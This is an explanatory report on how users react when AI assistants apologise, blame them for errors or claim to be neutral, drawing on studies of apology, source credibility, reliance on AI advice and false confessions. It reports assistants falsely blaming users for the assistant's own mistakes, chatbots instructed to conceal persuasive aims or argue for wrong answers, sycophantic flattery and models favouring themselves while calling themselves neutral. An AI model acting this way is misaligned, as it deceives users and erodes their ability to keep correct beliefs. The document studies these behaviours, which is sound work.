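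People preferred the explanatory apology ("I didn't account for the time zone difference") when the assistant got a reservation time wrong. They preferred the empathetic one when it gave sexist career advice, because the explanation referred to biases in the training data and some people took that as passing on the blame. They had no clear preference when it invented a citation. Among people who rejected an explanatory apology, about 12% complained that it made excuses or shifted blame, and about 19% complained that it contained unnecessary information.

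About 12% of participants' responses about the reservation error blamed the user's input or behaviour, without any prompting from the chatbot. These participants would have been receptive to a chatbot that told Alice she had entered the wrong time zone, even though she hadn't.

The study doesn't show how people respond to a chatbot that refuses to concede. The only conversation in which the chatbot stood by its mistake was an attention check. In the main conversations, Alice was always right, the chatbot always corrected itself and she was always satisfied. Participants were also judging an apology made to someone else, and people may react differently when the mistake has wasted their own time.

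Preferences and use can also differ. TU Dortmund reports an online experiment in which 261 people interacted with a conversational AI after a simulated failure. A human-like response and a technical explanation restored stated trust about equally, but more people kept using the system after the technical explanation.

Researchers don't yet have a dependable rule for matching apologies to errors. Zhang collected 743 observations in an online experiment that paired each of three kinds of robot failure with four responses: an apology citing an internal cause, an apology citing an external cause, a denial, and no attempt at repair. Attribution theory explained only part of the results, and people didn't separate a robot's failures of competence from its failures of integrity as neatly as the research on accountants would suggest. *AI apology* (2025), a review of studies published between 2020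 and 2023, also found inconsistencies across the field.

### From scripted robots to language models

In the blame experiments, nobody disputed that the team had lost, and the machine's accusation was a comment on that result. Pepper later contradicted its partners, but about new pictures, and it didn't blame them for disagreeing. In a dispute between a user and an assistant, they disagree about whether there was an error at all. The user can ask for evidence, and the assistant can provide it, back down or accuse the user again.

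That makes an accusation from an assistant more informative about how well it performs. Sam's and Pepper's remarks revealed little about how well they played, since the researchers had fixed the outcome. When an assistant gives the wrong year and then blames the user's clock, a user who knows the date sees two mistakes, so performance trust should fall further than it did in the games. A user who can't check the date might instead start to doubt the clock. The robot experiments can't show how large either effect would be.

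The scripts were also much blunter than most assistants. "Now it is your fault that we lost!" is clearly blame, while Gemini's suggestion of "a mix-up" attributes a fault without criticising anyone. None of these experiments compared open blame with a polite fault attribution, or compared either with a plain contradiction such as "The file ends at page eight." They therefore don't show that an assistant always loses trust when it points out a user's error.

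The stakes were low and the participants mostly young. Sam's players were between 20 and 34 and received chocolate for taking part. Pepper's were between 18 and 27 and thought they were competing for a chance to win a ten-euro gift card. Van der Hoorn and colleagues suspect that some players found it funny when a robot blamed the wrong person, which could help explain why it seemed not to matter whether the blame was correct. A programmer is unlikely to react that way when an agent deletes a project and says they ordered it.

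Pepper blamed someone once, and Sam commented three times in a single game. But people use an assistant for months, long enough to notice whether its admissions of fault reflect real errors. OLMo-2 usually conceded when challenged but kept most of its answers. Users who often see this may stop treating "You're right, I apologise" as a sign that the assistant has found an error. If so, the advantage that self-blame has in a single session would shrink over time, and even deserved apologies would become less effective.

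An apology from a language model may also lack what makes a human apology valuable. Buccella, D'Cruz and Magnus (2024) argue in *Chatbot Apologies* that chatbots aren't the kind of agent that can express remorse, take responsibility or repair a trusting relationship, even though they produce the words of an apology.

Even on a less strict view of apologies, an assistant usually has no basis for promising that a failure won't happen again, as Sam and Echo both did. People normally take such a promise as a reason to trust someone in future. But a correction in one conversation doesn't change the underlying model, so the next conversation starts with the same weakness unless the product saves a note or the developer fixes the fault.

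## Does an assistant become more believable by saying that it is neutral?

An assistant can tell the user to believe it because it has no bias or stake in the matter, instead of apologising or denying fault. Psychologists have studied for decades how people respond to biased sources, first newspapers and politicians and lately language models. But no published experiment seems to have tested the effect of claiming neutrality directly, by comparing an assistant that says it is neutral during a dispute with one that argues the same case without saying so.

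### What the claim is worth as evidence

The words "I am neutral" are evidence of neutrality only if neutral sources use them more often than biased sources do. The likelihood ratio measures this:

P(claims neutrality | unbiased) / P(claims neutrality | biased).

To update on the claim, a user multiplies the odds that the assistant is unbiased by this ratio. Suppose the user thinks there is a 70% chance that the assistant is unbiased, or odds of 7 to 3. If biased and unbiased assistants would both claim neutrality in 90% of disputes, the ratio is 0.9/0.9 = 1. The odds stay at 7 to 3, so the user's estimate should stay at 70%.

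A biased assistant is probably about as likely to call itself neutral as an unbiased one, because a company can make a model say this whatever its answers are like. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) ran an experiment with a chatbot that they had instructed to argue for a policy and to conceal that it was trying to persuade. Anyone who can write that instruction can also tell the chatbot to describe itself as impartial.

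Claiming to be neutral could even make an assistant less believable. Suppose unbiased assistants claimed neutrality in 30% of disputes and biased ones in 60%, perhaps because users challenge biased assistants more. The likelihood ratio would be 0.5, and a user who was 70% confident that the assistant was unbiased should drop to 54% after hearing the claim.

Better evidence would be something a biased assistant is unlikely to produce, such as a record of ruling against its own interest. Suppose users often ask an assistant to choose between its developer's product and a rival's. If an unbiased assistant would recommend the rival half the time and a biased one 10% of the time, a single recommendation of the rival has a likelihood ratio of 5 and should raise the user's confidence that the assistant is unbiased from 70% to 92%. But the user has to see the recommendation or get the record from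 someone else, because an assistant's description of its own record is just another claim.

Users who can open an assistant's sources can check a claim without deciding how far to trust the assistant. In a disagreement about a contract, for example, they can read the relevant clause, which is the same whether or not the assistant is biased. Links are weaker evidence on broad questions, because a biased assistant could cite only the accurate sources that support its side.

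Agreement from an independent party also helps, but another language model may not be independent enough. *Clash of Languages* (2026) measured how the political positions of 11 models shifted with the language of the prompt. The average pattern of shifts in ten models predicted the eleventh model's pattern fairly well, with a mean correlation of 0.61.

Even proof that an assistant is neutral would usually do little to settle a factual dispute. Suppose an assistant answers 95% of questions correctly if it is unbiased and 90% if it is biased. A user who gives it a 70% chance of being unbiased should expect it to be right 93.5% of the time. Proof that it is unbiased would raise that to only 95%. Bing had nothing to gain from the year being 2022, but it was still wrong about the year when it asked a user to trust it because it was Bing.

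### Trusted and distrusted sources

People judge sources by reputation, which can have a large effect. Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave history students at Yale a booklet of four articles on controversial subjects. One article discussed whether anyone could yet build a practical atomic-powered submarine. Some students read it under the name of the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94% of the class considered trustworthy, and others under the name of the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, which 1% considered trustworthy.

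The students gave their opinions five days before the reading, immediately after it and four weeks later. The main analysis covered the 61 students who were present all three times. In the table, net change is the percentage of cases in which a student moved towards the article's position minus the percentage in which a student moved away from it. The last row combines two of the published figures.

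| Measure | Trusted source | Distrusted source |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions answered correctly after reading | 84.0% | 81.5% |
| Net change of opinion straight after reading | 23.0% | 6.6% |
| Net change of opinion after four weeks | 12.3% | 14.0% |

Students learned about as much from sources they distrusted as from sources they trusted. They were slower to accept the distrusted sources' conclusions, but this difference disappeared within a month. Hovland and Weiss thought that students had stopped connecting the argument with its source, so their distrust no longer kept them from accepting it. If the same happens with assistants, a user who rejects a false claim today because the assistant seems biased may partly believe it a month later.

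None of these sources claimed to be trustworthy. The students already had views about Oppenheimer and *Pravda*, so the experiment shows the value of an existing reputation, which a source can't gain just by claiming it. The experiment also can't show whether trust makes a source more persuasive or distrust makes it less persuasive. Hovland and Weiss favoured the second explanation but noted that they had no neutral source for comparison.

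Well-known sources also differ in other ways. *When Do Sources Persuade* (2022) objects that when an experiment compares *The New York Times* with a personal blog, for example, the effect might come from familiarity rather than credibility. Oppenheimer also had far more expertise in atomic power than *Pravda*, so the students had reasons to prefer him that were unrelated to honesty.

In 1978 Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken distinguished two ways a speaker can be biased. A speaker with a knowledge bias misunderstands the facts, perhaps because of their background. A speaker with a reporting bias knows the facts but won't state them accurately, perhaps to please an audience. In their experiment, a speech in favour of protecting the environment was more persuasive when people had expected the speaker to side with business. This is similar to an assistant ruling against its own interest.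 When neither background nor audience explains why someone took a position, the facts become a more likely explanation.

An assistant that says "I have no stake" denies only a reporting bias. In the disputes about dates and news, the assistants' problem was a knowledge bias, because their training data was out of date. An assistant could truthfully say that it gained nothing from denying the capture of Nicolás Maduro, but that would not help the user find out whether he had been captured.

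In 2020 Laura Wallace, Duane Wegener and Richard Petty found that people distinguish biased sources from dishonest ones, and that a source loses credibility when it seems biased even if people think it is honest. For example, a grandparent may sincerely call a grandchild the best pianist in the school and still be biased. So even if an assistant convinces a user that it is sincere, the user may still doubt that it is neutral.

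A bias that people know about can be less of a problem than one they don't. In *Source Credibility in Social Judgment*, Birnbaum and Stegner (1979) asked people to value hypothetical used cars using estimates from sources who varied in mechanical expertise and were described as a friend of the buyer, a friend of the seller or neutral. A buyer who knows that an estimate comes from the seller's friend can mark it down and still use it. An assistant that says it has no bias implies that the user doesn't need to make such an adjustment. But in this experiment the researchers, who had no stake in the sale, described the sources as neutral, so it didn't test whether people believe a source that calls itself neutral.

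### Why the other side seems biased

Claiming neutrality during a disagreement is also badly timed, because people tend to see anyone who disagrees with them as biased. Kennedy and Pronin (2008) showed this in a series of studies in *When disagreement gets ugly*, then examined how people act on that perception. Psychology in Action's *Biased About Biases* describes the study designs.

In one study, participants read a university president's views on affirmative action. The more they disagreed with her, the more biased they thought she was. Whether her position was moderate or extreme made no significant difference. In another, participants decided how to deal with a US senator who opposed them on an issue they cared about. Those who had read that the senator was prone to bias were more inclined to attack the senator's credibility, and less inclined to listen, than those who had read that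 the senator was objective. Nearly everyone still preferred cooperation overall.

In another study, participants saw opponents who used aggressive tactics as more biased and were more willing to respond aggressively. Kennedy and Pronin call the resulting cycle a bias-perception conflict spiral, in which each side's suspicion leads it to act in ways that confirm the other's.

These studies were of people. If users treat assistants the same way, a user who is sure of the facts will already suspect the assistant of bias when it says it has none. Claiming to be neutral in a disagreement also implies that the other party's judgement is off. A user who hears this as an accusation has a reason to attack the assistant's credibility instead of opening the file.

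Pronin's work also explains why a sincere claim of neutrality is poor evidence. The bias blind spot is the tendency to notice bias in other people much more easily than in oneself. People usually experience their own bias as common sense, so they can look for it honestly and find nothing. Language models can't reliably identify how they reached an answer, so their claims of neutrality are no better as evidence.

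### Do people already think machines are neutral?

The communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar proposed in 2008 that people assume something is objective if a machine selected or produced it, a rule of thumb now called the machine heuristic. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) cites several findings that fit this idea. In one study, people who considered medical decisions made with AI support saw the systems as "objective, secure and impartial", even when the systems reproduced biases from their training data. In another, people thought bad intentions and self-interest played a smaller part in algorithmic decisions than in human ones.

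Users who already assume that an assistant is neutral learn little when it says so. The statement might remind them of their assumption or make them wonder for the first time whether it is true.

The assumption of neutrality seems to weaken when people read assistants' answers about politics. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked 10,007 Americans to compare anonymous answers from 24 models on 30 political topics and judge their slant, collecting 180,126 judgements. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that both Democrats and Republicans thought nearly all the models favoured Democratic views. People saw Google's Gemini models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted. On 18 of the 30 topics, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning, according to an article from Stanford Graduate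 School of Business.

The researchers told Fox Business, in *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*, that they had studied how users perceive the models, not what the companies intended. These perceptions still matter for neutrality claims, because users did not see the models as neutral even though a developer had aimed for neutrality.

Westwood and colleagues also tried instructing the models to take a neutral stance. People then saw less slant, and Republicans became modestly more interested in using the models. But the models' answers had also changed to include more words expressing ambivalence, so people were responding to more balanced answers. The result doesn't show how people would respond if a model gave the same answer as before and added that it was neutral. The researchers also found that models were poor at judging whether people would see another model's answer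 as biased, which is another reason to doubt a model's judgment of its own neutrality.

Tests of newer models give similar but less settled results. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that most of the six models in a *Washington Post* investigation leaned left, including some that their makers market as conservative, while Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both political perspectives in 93% of cases. But the newspaper had limited answers to 30 words. The LessWrong post *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias* repeated the test with the same instructions and got similar results. The share of answers giving only left-leaning arguments fell to 62% without the word limit, and to 34% without any of the newspaper's standing instructions.

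So a model's slant depends partly on how someone asks the question and in which language. *Clash of Languages* found that slant shifted with language in all 11 models it tested. The shifts varied by topic, so a developer can't correct them by adding a fixed amount for each language. An assistant that says "I am neutral" in an English conversation about energy is making a general claim that may be false in Hindi, or in English on another subject.

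### Warnings, labels and disclosures

Several recent experiments changed what people believed about a chatbot's neutrality or aims, then measured how much the chatbot persuaded them. In every experiment, the researchers told participants about the chatbot, so the studies test the effect of the belief rather than the effect of a chatbot's own claims about itself.

For *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one view that most economists reject, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Each participant had a three-round conversation with ChatGPT, which was instructed to argue for the economists' view without making anything up. Beforehand, one group read that ChatGPT's training data was skewed towards the opposing party's views. A second group read this along with facts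 linking Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, to that party. A third read only that AI systems may be biased despite efforts to make them balanced, and a control group read nothing.

Agreement with the mistaken view fell by 1.20 points on a five-point scale in the control group and by 0.86 points in the group that read about both the training data and Altman, a 28% reduction in persuasion. The warning about training data alone reduced persuasion by 23%. The general notice made no measurable difference, although the results are also consistent with a reduction of up to about a sixth.

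| Experiment | What the researchers told people | Effect on persuasion | Effect on trust or liking |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | AI may be biased | None detected | Not compared here |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | ChatGPT is biased against your party | Down 28% | Trust in chatbots slightly lower |
| Orchinik and Rand | AI can have motives and someone can prompt it to persuade | Down 48% | No significant change in trust in AI |
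| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | This is an AI | None of any size | No change in warmth |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | These are the chatbot's instructions to persuade you | Down by about half | Chatbot rated 5 points colder out of 100 |
| *Warning labels* | This AI is sycophantic | Little effect | Trust and perceived objectivity slightly lower |

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) combined two experiments with 3,208 Americans, who talked to a model that was trying to change their political views. A general warning reduced the model's effect on their views by 48%. That is a large reduction, but the chatbots moved people in the control groups by only about 8 points out of 100. Also telling people which way the model would argue had no detectable further effect.

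That warning worked although it named no direction, while DiGiuseppe and Robison's general notice didn't work. Their notice described bias as a flaw that developers try to remove, whereas the warning that worked described models as having motives and possibly manipulating people. People may discount a source more when they suspect a purpose than when they hear that it is imperfect. This is only a guess, because the experiments also used different topics and models.

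Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's results support the same conclusion. Their chatbot moved 1,500 British adults by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale with no disclosure and by 13.1 with a prominent label saying the content was AI-generated. When the disclosure also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the one to conceal its goal, the shift fell to 6.3 points. The simple label probably failed to reduce the shift because 98% to 99% of people in every group, including the one without a label, knew they had been talking to an AI.

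The exception in the table concerns flattery. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people discussed a real conflict in their lives with an AI that flattered them. Warnings about sycophancy made the AI seem less objective, by about a tenth of a standard deviation, but had limited effect on how susceptible people were to its advice. Perhaps people had less reason to resist a chatbot that agreed with them.

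People become harder to persuade when they learn that a chatbot is biased against them or trying to persuade them. It doesn't follow that assuring them of its neutrality would make them easier to persuade. DiGiuseppe and Robison suggest that chatbots persuade people partly because people see them as neutral. If so, most users already assume that an assistant is neutral, and a claim of neutrality could add little.

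Discounting a biased source is not always good. ChatGPT was arguing truthfully for the view of most economists, so people who read that it was biased were more likely to keep a mistaken belief. They also wrote more and argued more, similar to how Kennedy and Pronin's participants became more combative towards a senator they thought was biased.

Two other studies suggest that the content of an argument matters more than the standing of its source. *Just the Facts* (2026) examined why conversations with AI reduce belief in conspiracy theories. When participants explained what had persuaded them, they overwhelmingly mentioned facts, evidence and logic tailored to their own case, and far fewer mentioned the AI's trustworthiness or expertise. Those who weren't persuaded complained of thin evidence and a lack of objectivity. People don't always know what changed their minds, so these explanations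 are weaker evidence than an experiment that varied the facts and the source separately.

In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), 83 people prepared for an online discussion with a chatbot that was balanced, agreed with them or opposed them. Average trust was 5.49 for the balanced chatbot, 5.17 for the agreeing one and 4.56 for the opposing one. Participants rated the balanced chatbot on how it discussed the issue. An assistant that disagrees with a user is in the position of the opposing chatbot, which participants trusted least even though some praised its reasoning. If the assistant took a balanced position on a question such as today's date, it would no longer be giving an answer.

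### Does an assistant really have no stake?

"I have no stake in this" sounds more plausible from an assistant than from a person, because an assistant owns nothing and has no career to protect. But a model can favour one side without gaining anything, and researchers can measure whether it does.

*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) reports 72 experiments on eight widely used models. In the first, the researchers gave a model its own name, a competitor's name and a list of pleasant and unpleasant words, and asked it to write one of the names after each word. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 matched the words in their own favour between 87% and 98% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from an even-handed model.

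When the researchers used GPT-4o through the developer interface, the preference disappeared. The public website gives the model standing instructions that include its name, but the developer interface doesn't. When the researchers told GPT-4o that it was ChatGPT, it again favoured ChatGPT over Gemini, in 94% of its answers. When they told it that it was Gemini, it favoured Gemini almost every time. It also favoured the company behind whichever identity it was given.

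Word matching is very different from giving advice, so the researchers also asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash to rate job candidates, security software and medical chatbots. Each candidate had praised one AI model and dismissed another, and each product ran on one model or its rival. The ratings favoured the option linked to the model's assigned identity 65.6% of the time. The differences were small, often less than a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale, and Gemini showed no preference in three of its 12 tests and the opposite preference in one.

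The researchers then repeated half of these tests with an added instruction to be "neutral and unbiased", and the rate fell to 64.9%. This may be the study's most useful result for users, because it shows that a model told to be neutral can remain about as biased as before. If such a model then described itself as neutral, it would be repeating its instructions.

These models are more than a year old, and newer ones may behave differently. The tests also involved products and job candidates, not disputes with users. In a dispute, the nearest thing an assistant has to a stake is its own earlier answer. Kumaran and colleagues found that the models they tested favoured their earlier answer when they could see it. That finding would contradict such a model's claim to have no stake in an argument about its last reply.

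### Declining to take sides

None of this counts against an assistant that declines to give an opinion on a contested question of values. If a user asks whether abortion should be legal, the assistant might set out the main positions, decline to choose between them, and perhaps describe itself as neutral. It isn't using its neutrality as a reason for the user to believe anything, so the user doesn't need to trust that description. They can check whether each side would recognise its own case in the reply, and they can ask again from the other side's point of view to see whether the assistant treats both alike.

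In a dispute, the assistant instead uses the same words to support a factual claim, such as what page nine of a contract says.

Many political questions involve both facts and values. Economists have evidence on whether rent control reduces the supply of affordable housing. Whether a city should accept fewer new homes in return for protecting existing tenants depends on what people value. An assistant can reasonably decline to answer the second question. If it also declined to answer the first to look impartial, it would be withholding information that could help the user make up their own mind.

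Developers who reward the appearance of neutrality may get evasion. *Beyond Bias Scores* (2025) describes a failure in small language models that it calls vacuous neutrality, in which a model scores low on a bias test only because it guesses at random, declines to answer indiscriminately or keeps choosing the same option. Such a model's claim to be unbiased would be partly justified, but users would still have no reason to believe its answers.

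## Do people keep a correct answer when they are told the mistake is theirs?

An assistant that blames the user adds no evidence about the disputed question, and the user still has to choose between their own answer and the assistant's. Researchers have measured this choice when an AI simply disagrees with people and when a chatbot argues with them, but no published experiment seems to have measured it when a chatbot also tells people that the mistake is theirs. The nearest evidence comes from psychology experiments in which one person falsely accuses another.

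### Switching when wrong and staying when right

*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces two measures of appropriate reliance that Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023. People first answer a question alone, then see the AI's answer, then answer again. The measures use only cases where either the person's first answer or the AI's answer was right, but not both.

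- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the user switches, out of those where the user was wrong and the assistant right.
- Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which the user stays put, out of those where the user was right and the assistant wrong.

*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that both measures would ideally be 100%. Someone who always gives in would score 100% on the first and 0% on the second, so a count of how often users accept the assistant's answer can't show whether they rely on it appropriately.

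In this invented example, users disagree with an assistant on 100 yes-or-no questions. The assistant is right on 60 and the users are right on 40. In one version the assistant only states its answer, and in the other it also says that the user must have misread the question.

| | Plain disagreement | With blame |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong users who switch, out of 60 | 36 | 45 |
| Right users who stay, out of 40 | 32 | 22 |
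| Relative AI reliance | 60% | 75% |
| Relative self-reliance | 80% | 55% |
| Answers changed | 44 | 63 |
| Final answers correct | 68 | 67 |

Users change 19 more answers when the assistant blames them than when it doesn't. Nine of those extra changes replace a wrong answer and ten replace a right one, so users end up with one fewer correct answer.

The effect on accuracy depends on how often the assistant is right. If *p* is the share of disagreements in which the assistant is right, *r* is relative AI reliance and *s* is relative self-reliance, the share of correct final answers is

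*pr* + (1 − *p*)*s*.

With these invented rates, blame would improve accuracy whenever *p* is above 62.5%. In the earlier general-knowledge example, the assistant was right in 83% of disagreements, so blame would raise accuracy from 63% to 72%. In the example about what the user typed, the assistant was right in only 16%, so blame would lower accuracy from 77% to 58%. Extra pressure to switch would therefore do the most harm in disputes where the user is better placed to know, as in most of the public cases.

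### Chatbots that argue against a correct answer

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test of whether people keep a correct answer. In its first three experiments, students answered 30 two-option questions. One asked when a sourdough starter that doubles every day reaches half of its day-10 size. The correct answer is day 9, though day 5 is tempting. The students then discussed five of the questions by text with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and answered those five again. The researchers had told the model which answer to argue for and had allowed it to make things up.

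In the third experiment, the last question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average. When the model argued for the wrong answer, 58% of the students kept their correct one. Of the other students, who saw only a line stating that the wrong answer was correct, 83% kept theirs.

Among students who were told the correct answer after each earlier question, 67% gave in to a model that had been right four times in a row, and 21% gave in to one that had been wrong four times. Without that feedback, the model's record made no detectable difference: 38% gave in to the model that had been right and 48% to the one that had been wrong. Users don't get that feedback in most disputes with an assistant.

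A fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers, who were other participants arguing for an assigned answer. In the last conversation, the adviser always opposed the person's answer and was right about half the time, so both reliance measures can be calculated.

| Adviser | Relative AI reliance (or its human equivalent) | Relative self-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78% | 37% |
| Another participant | 65% | 67% |

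These rates imply that people changed their answers about 70% of the time after talking to GPT-5 and 49% of the time after talking to a person. Yet about 58% of those who talked to GPT-5 ended up with the right answer, compared with about 66% of those who talked to a person. The difference in accuracy could be due to chance, but the difference in influence is unlikely to be. So a chatbot can have more influence than a person without improving accuracy, as in the invented example, even when it blames no one.

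GPT-4.5 conceded in 54% of the conversations where it had to defend the wrong answer about the sourdough. GPT-5 never conceded in 702 conversations, though the researchers had by then removed the two questions that drew the most concessions.

Jones and colleagues also labelled the tactics in 3,563 conversations. They had no category for blaming the other person, but they did have one for flattery. A chatbot that flattered someone in its first message was more likely to win them over, even after accounting for how the person had opened the conversation. Chatbots that appealed to authority were less likely to succeed, although this link disappeared when the researchers considered all the tactics together. These are correlations, since nobody assigned the tactics at random, but they give some reason to doubt that blame would persuade people better than polite argument.

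People resisted wrong answers more in an earlier quiz experiment. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet misled people more often than paid human persuaders did, but fewer than half of the quiz takers followed either one to a wrong answer. Persuasion by a chatbot can also help people who are wrong. When the persuaders argued for the truth, quiz takers got 82% of answers right with Claude and 78% with a human, compared with about 70% when they worked alone.

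### What disagreement does to self-confidence

People may keep an answer but become less sure of it. In *To Err Is AI!*, He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) asked 234 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine. An AI then gave its verdict and highlighted the words that led to it. The AI was right on 80% of the reviews, while people who had seen its advice were right on 64%.

People rated their confidence on a five-point scale before and after the advice. On average, it rose by 0.38 points when the AI agreed with their first answer and fell by 0.42 when it disagreed. Those who switched to the AI's answer were also less confident in it than they had been in their first answer, by 0.32 points on average.

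| After the AI disagreed, the person | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|
| Rightly switched | −0.34 |
| Wrongly switched | −0.23 |
| Rightly stayed | −0.41 |
| Wrongly stayed | −0.48 |

People who kept a correct answer lost more confidence than people who gave one up. These changes varied widely between people, with standard deviations of around one point, so the differences between the four groups may mean little. But the figures contain no evidence that people who doubt themselves more after a disagreement are more likely to have been wrong.

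Some loss of confidence is reasonable when an AI that is right 80% of the time disagrees. People in this study probably gave its disagreement too little weight, since they switched in only 31% of disagreements and thought the AI was right on about six reviews in ten. This is consistent with the low rate at which students followed a one-line hint. A verdict with some highlighted words gives people much less reason to switch than a chatbot that answers their objections does.

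With practice in finding the AI's errors, people's relative AI reliance fell from 38% to 30% and their relative self-reliance from 64% to 61%. The researchers had hoped the practice would improve people's judgement of when to follow the AI, but it seems to have made them more wary of it without helping them to spot its mistakes.

*Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) found, in an experiment on logic puzzles with 249 people, that those who overrated their own performance relied on the AI too little. A tutorial then showed people which answers they had got wrong and explained why. This made their self-ratings more accurate. Those who had overrated themselves began to rely on the AI more appropriately, though the gain wasn't statistically significant. Those who had underrated themselves did significantly worse afterwards. The researchers suggest that learning how good they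 were led these people to think they were better than the AI.

Blame may not work on an overconfident user the way this tutorial did, because the tutorial gave people the correct answers and the reasons for them. An assistant that says "you must have misread it" faults the user without giving them what they would need to check whether that is true.

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, tested three ways to correct people's confidence in single answers. Two worked: asking people to consider why they might be wrong, and showing them how well their confidence had matched their accuracy. In a later study of predictions made with an AI's help, people whose confidence had been calibrated rejected fewer correct suggestions and performed better overall. However, they accepted wrong suggestions about as often as before, so calibration did not help them keep their own correct answers.

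### Trust in the assistant and warnings about its errors

A user's decision also depends on how much they already trust the assistant. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, had people solve 30 problems in a row with a simulated AI. After each problem, they learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Some participants answered school science questions, and others were doctors making diagnoses from lists of symptoms.

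The more people trusted the AI after one problem, the more often they switched to its answer on the next. Doctors accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise. The researchers observed people's trust instead of setting it, so other differences between people or problems may explain part of the link.

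They then tested remedies in separate experiments. When trust was above 8, the AI added one or two reasons why its answer might be wrong. People then accepted fewer wrong answers and made more accurate decisions. A forced ten-second pause before the final answer also reduced over-reliance in the science task. Showing the reasons every time worked less well, perhaps because people stopped reading them closely.

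A general warning is simpler, but its effects are modest. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, told students to imagine they were clinicians diagnosing an invented disease from pictures of dark and light cells. The more common colour decided the diagnosis, and the students could see the cells for themselves. The AI always misdiagnosed one type of sample, in which 40% of the cells were dark.

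Before starting, one group read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another read that 80% were correct, and a third read nothing about its accuracy. Over the first ten misleading samples, the uninformed group increasingly followed the AI's wrong advice. In the second five of those ten, it made significantly more mistakes than the group that had read about the 20%. The two informed groups didn't differ significantly from each other, so this experiment is better evidence for giving people an error rate than for wording it negatively.

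The uninformed students put the AI's error rate at 22% on average, close to the true 17%, but still followed its bad advice. Their estimate didn't help them recognize which answers to reject, even with the evidence on the screen. In a third experiment, people who had both a warning and the AI's advice still made more mistakes than people who worked without the AI.

### False accusations and memory

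In all of these experiments, the AI challenged people's answers. When an assistant blames a user, the user also has to judge a claim about what they did, such as "you typed the wrong date". Experiments on false confessions are closer to that situation, although the accusers are people.

Kassin and Kiechel (1996), in *The Social Psychology of False Confessions*, had 75 students type letters on a computer at either a slow or a fast pace. The experimenter warned them not to touch the ALT key. After a minute the computer crashed, as the researchers had programmed it to, and the experimenter accused the student of pressing the key. All the students were innocent, and at first they denied it. For half of them, a supposed bystander, who was working with the researchers, then said she had seen them do it.

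The experimenter asked each student to sign a confession. Afterwards someone waiting outside, also part of the experiment, asked what had happened. If the student expressed guilt for the crash, the researchers counted this as a sign that the student believed the accusation. Horselenberg, Merckelbach and Josephs (2003), in *Individual differences and false confessions*, report the rates in each group:

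| Pace and witness | Signed a confession | Seemed to believe it |
|---|---|---|
| Slow, no witness | 35% | 0% |
| Fast, no witness | 65% | 12% |
| Slow, witness | 89% | 44% |
| Fast, witness | 100% | 65% |

Across all groups, 69% signed, 28% seemed to believe they had pressed the key, and 9% invented details of how it happened.

These results show that people can give in without being convinced. A third of the students in the first group signed, but none of them seemed to think they had done it. Students commonly believed they had done it only when someone claimed to have seen them do it. Typing fast also made people easier to convince, presumably because they remembered less clearly which keys they had touched. A user who has quickly typed a long request may be just as unsure what it said.

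Critics have questioned how closely the experiment resembles a real accusation, because the students lost nothing by signing and few real interrogations involve an independent eyewitness. In a version by Horselenberg and colleagues, the experimenter herself claimed to have seen the student press the forbidden key, and anyone who signed would lose 80% of the fee for taking part. The computer's record confirmed that none of the students had pressed the key, but 82% still signed, 42% said they were fully responsible and 58% described when, why or how they had pressed it.

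The second experiment was small, with 34 students, all women, and the published percentages fit a total of 33. It had no group that went through the crash without someone claiming to have seen the mistake, so it can't show how much the claim added. The researchers also asked what could have happened, while Kassin and Kiechel told people to try to remember what did happen. Some of the invented details may therefore have been guesses at an explanation. More students gave details than accepted full responsibility, which supports that reading.

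It is also uncertain whether people who accept blame believe they made the mistake. Someone who tells a stranger "I hit the wrong key" may just be giving the shortest explanation of an awkward situation. *Innocent but Proven Guilty* presents the view that such remarks indicated belief as Kassin and Kiechel's argument rather than as an established fact.

The crash experiment also covers only half of what the two reliance measures cover. Since everyone in it is normally innocent, it shows how often people give in to a false charge but not whether the same pressure gets more admissions from people who did press the key. Another common design, the cheating test, can show both. *Interview and interrogation methods and their effects on true and false confessions*, a systematic review, describes how an accomplice persuades some participants to help with a problem that each was supposed to solve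 alone. The researchers then accuse everyone of cheating. *False Confessions*, another review, covered 17 studies that used a cheating test, 12 that used the computer crash and 11 that analysed real cases or interrogations.

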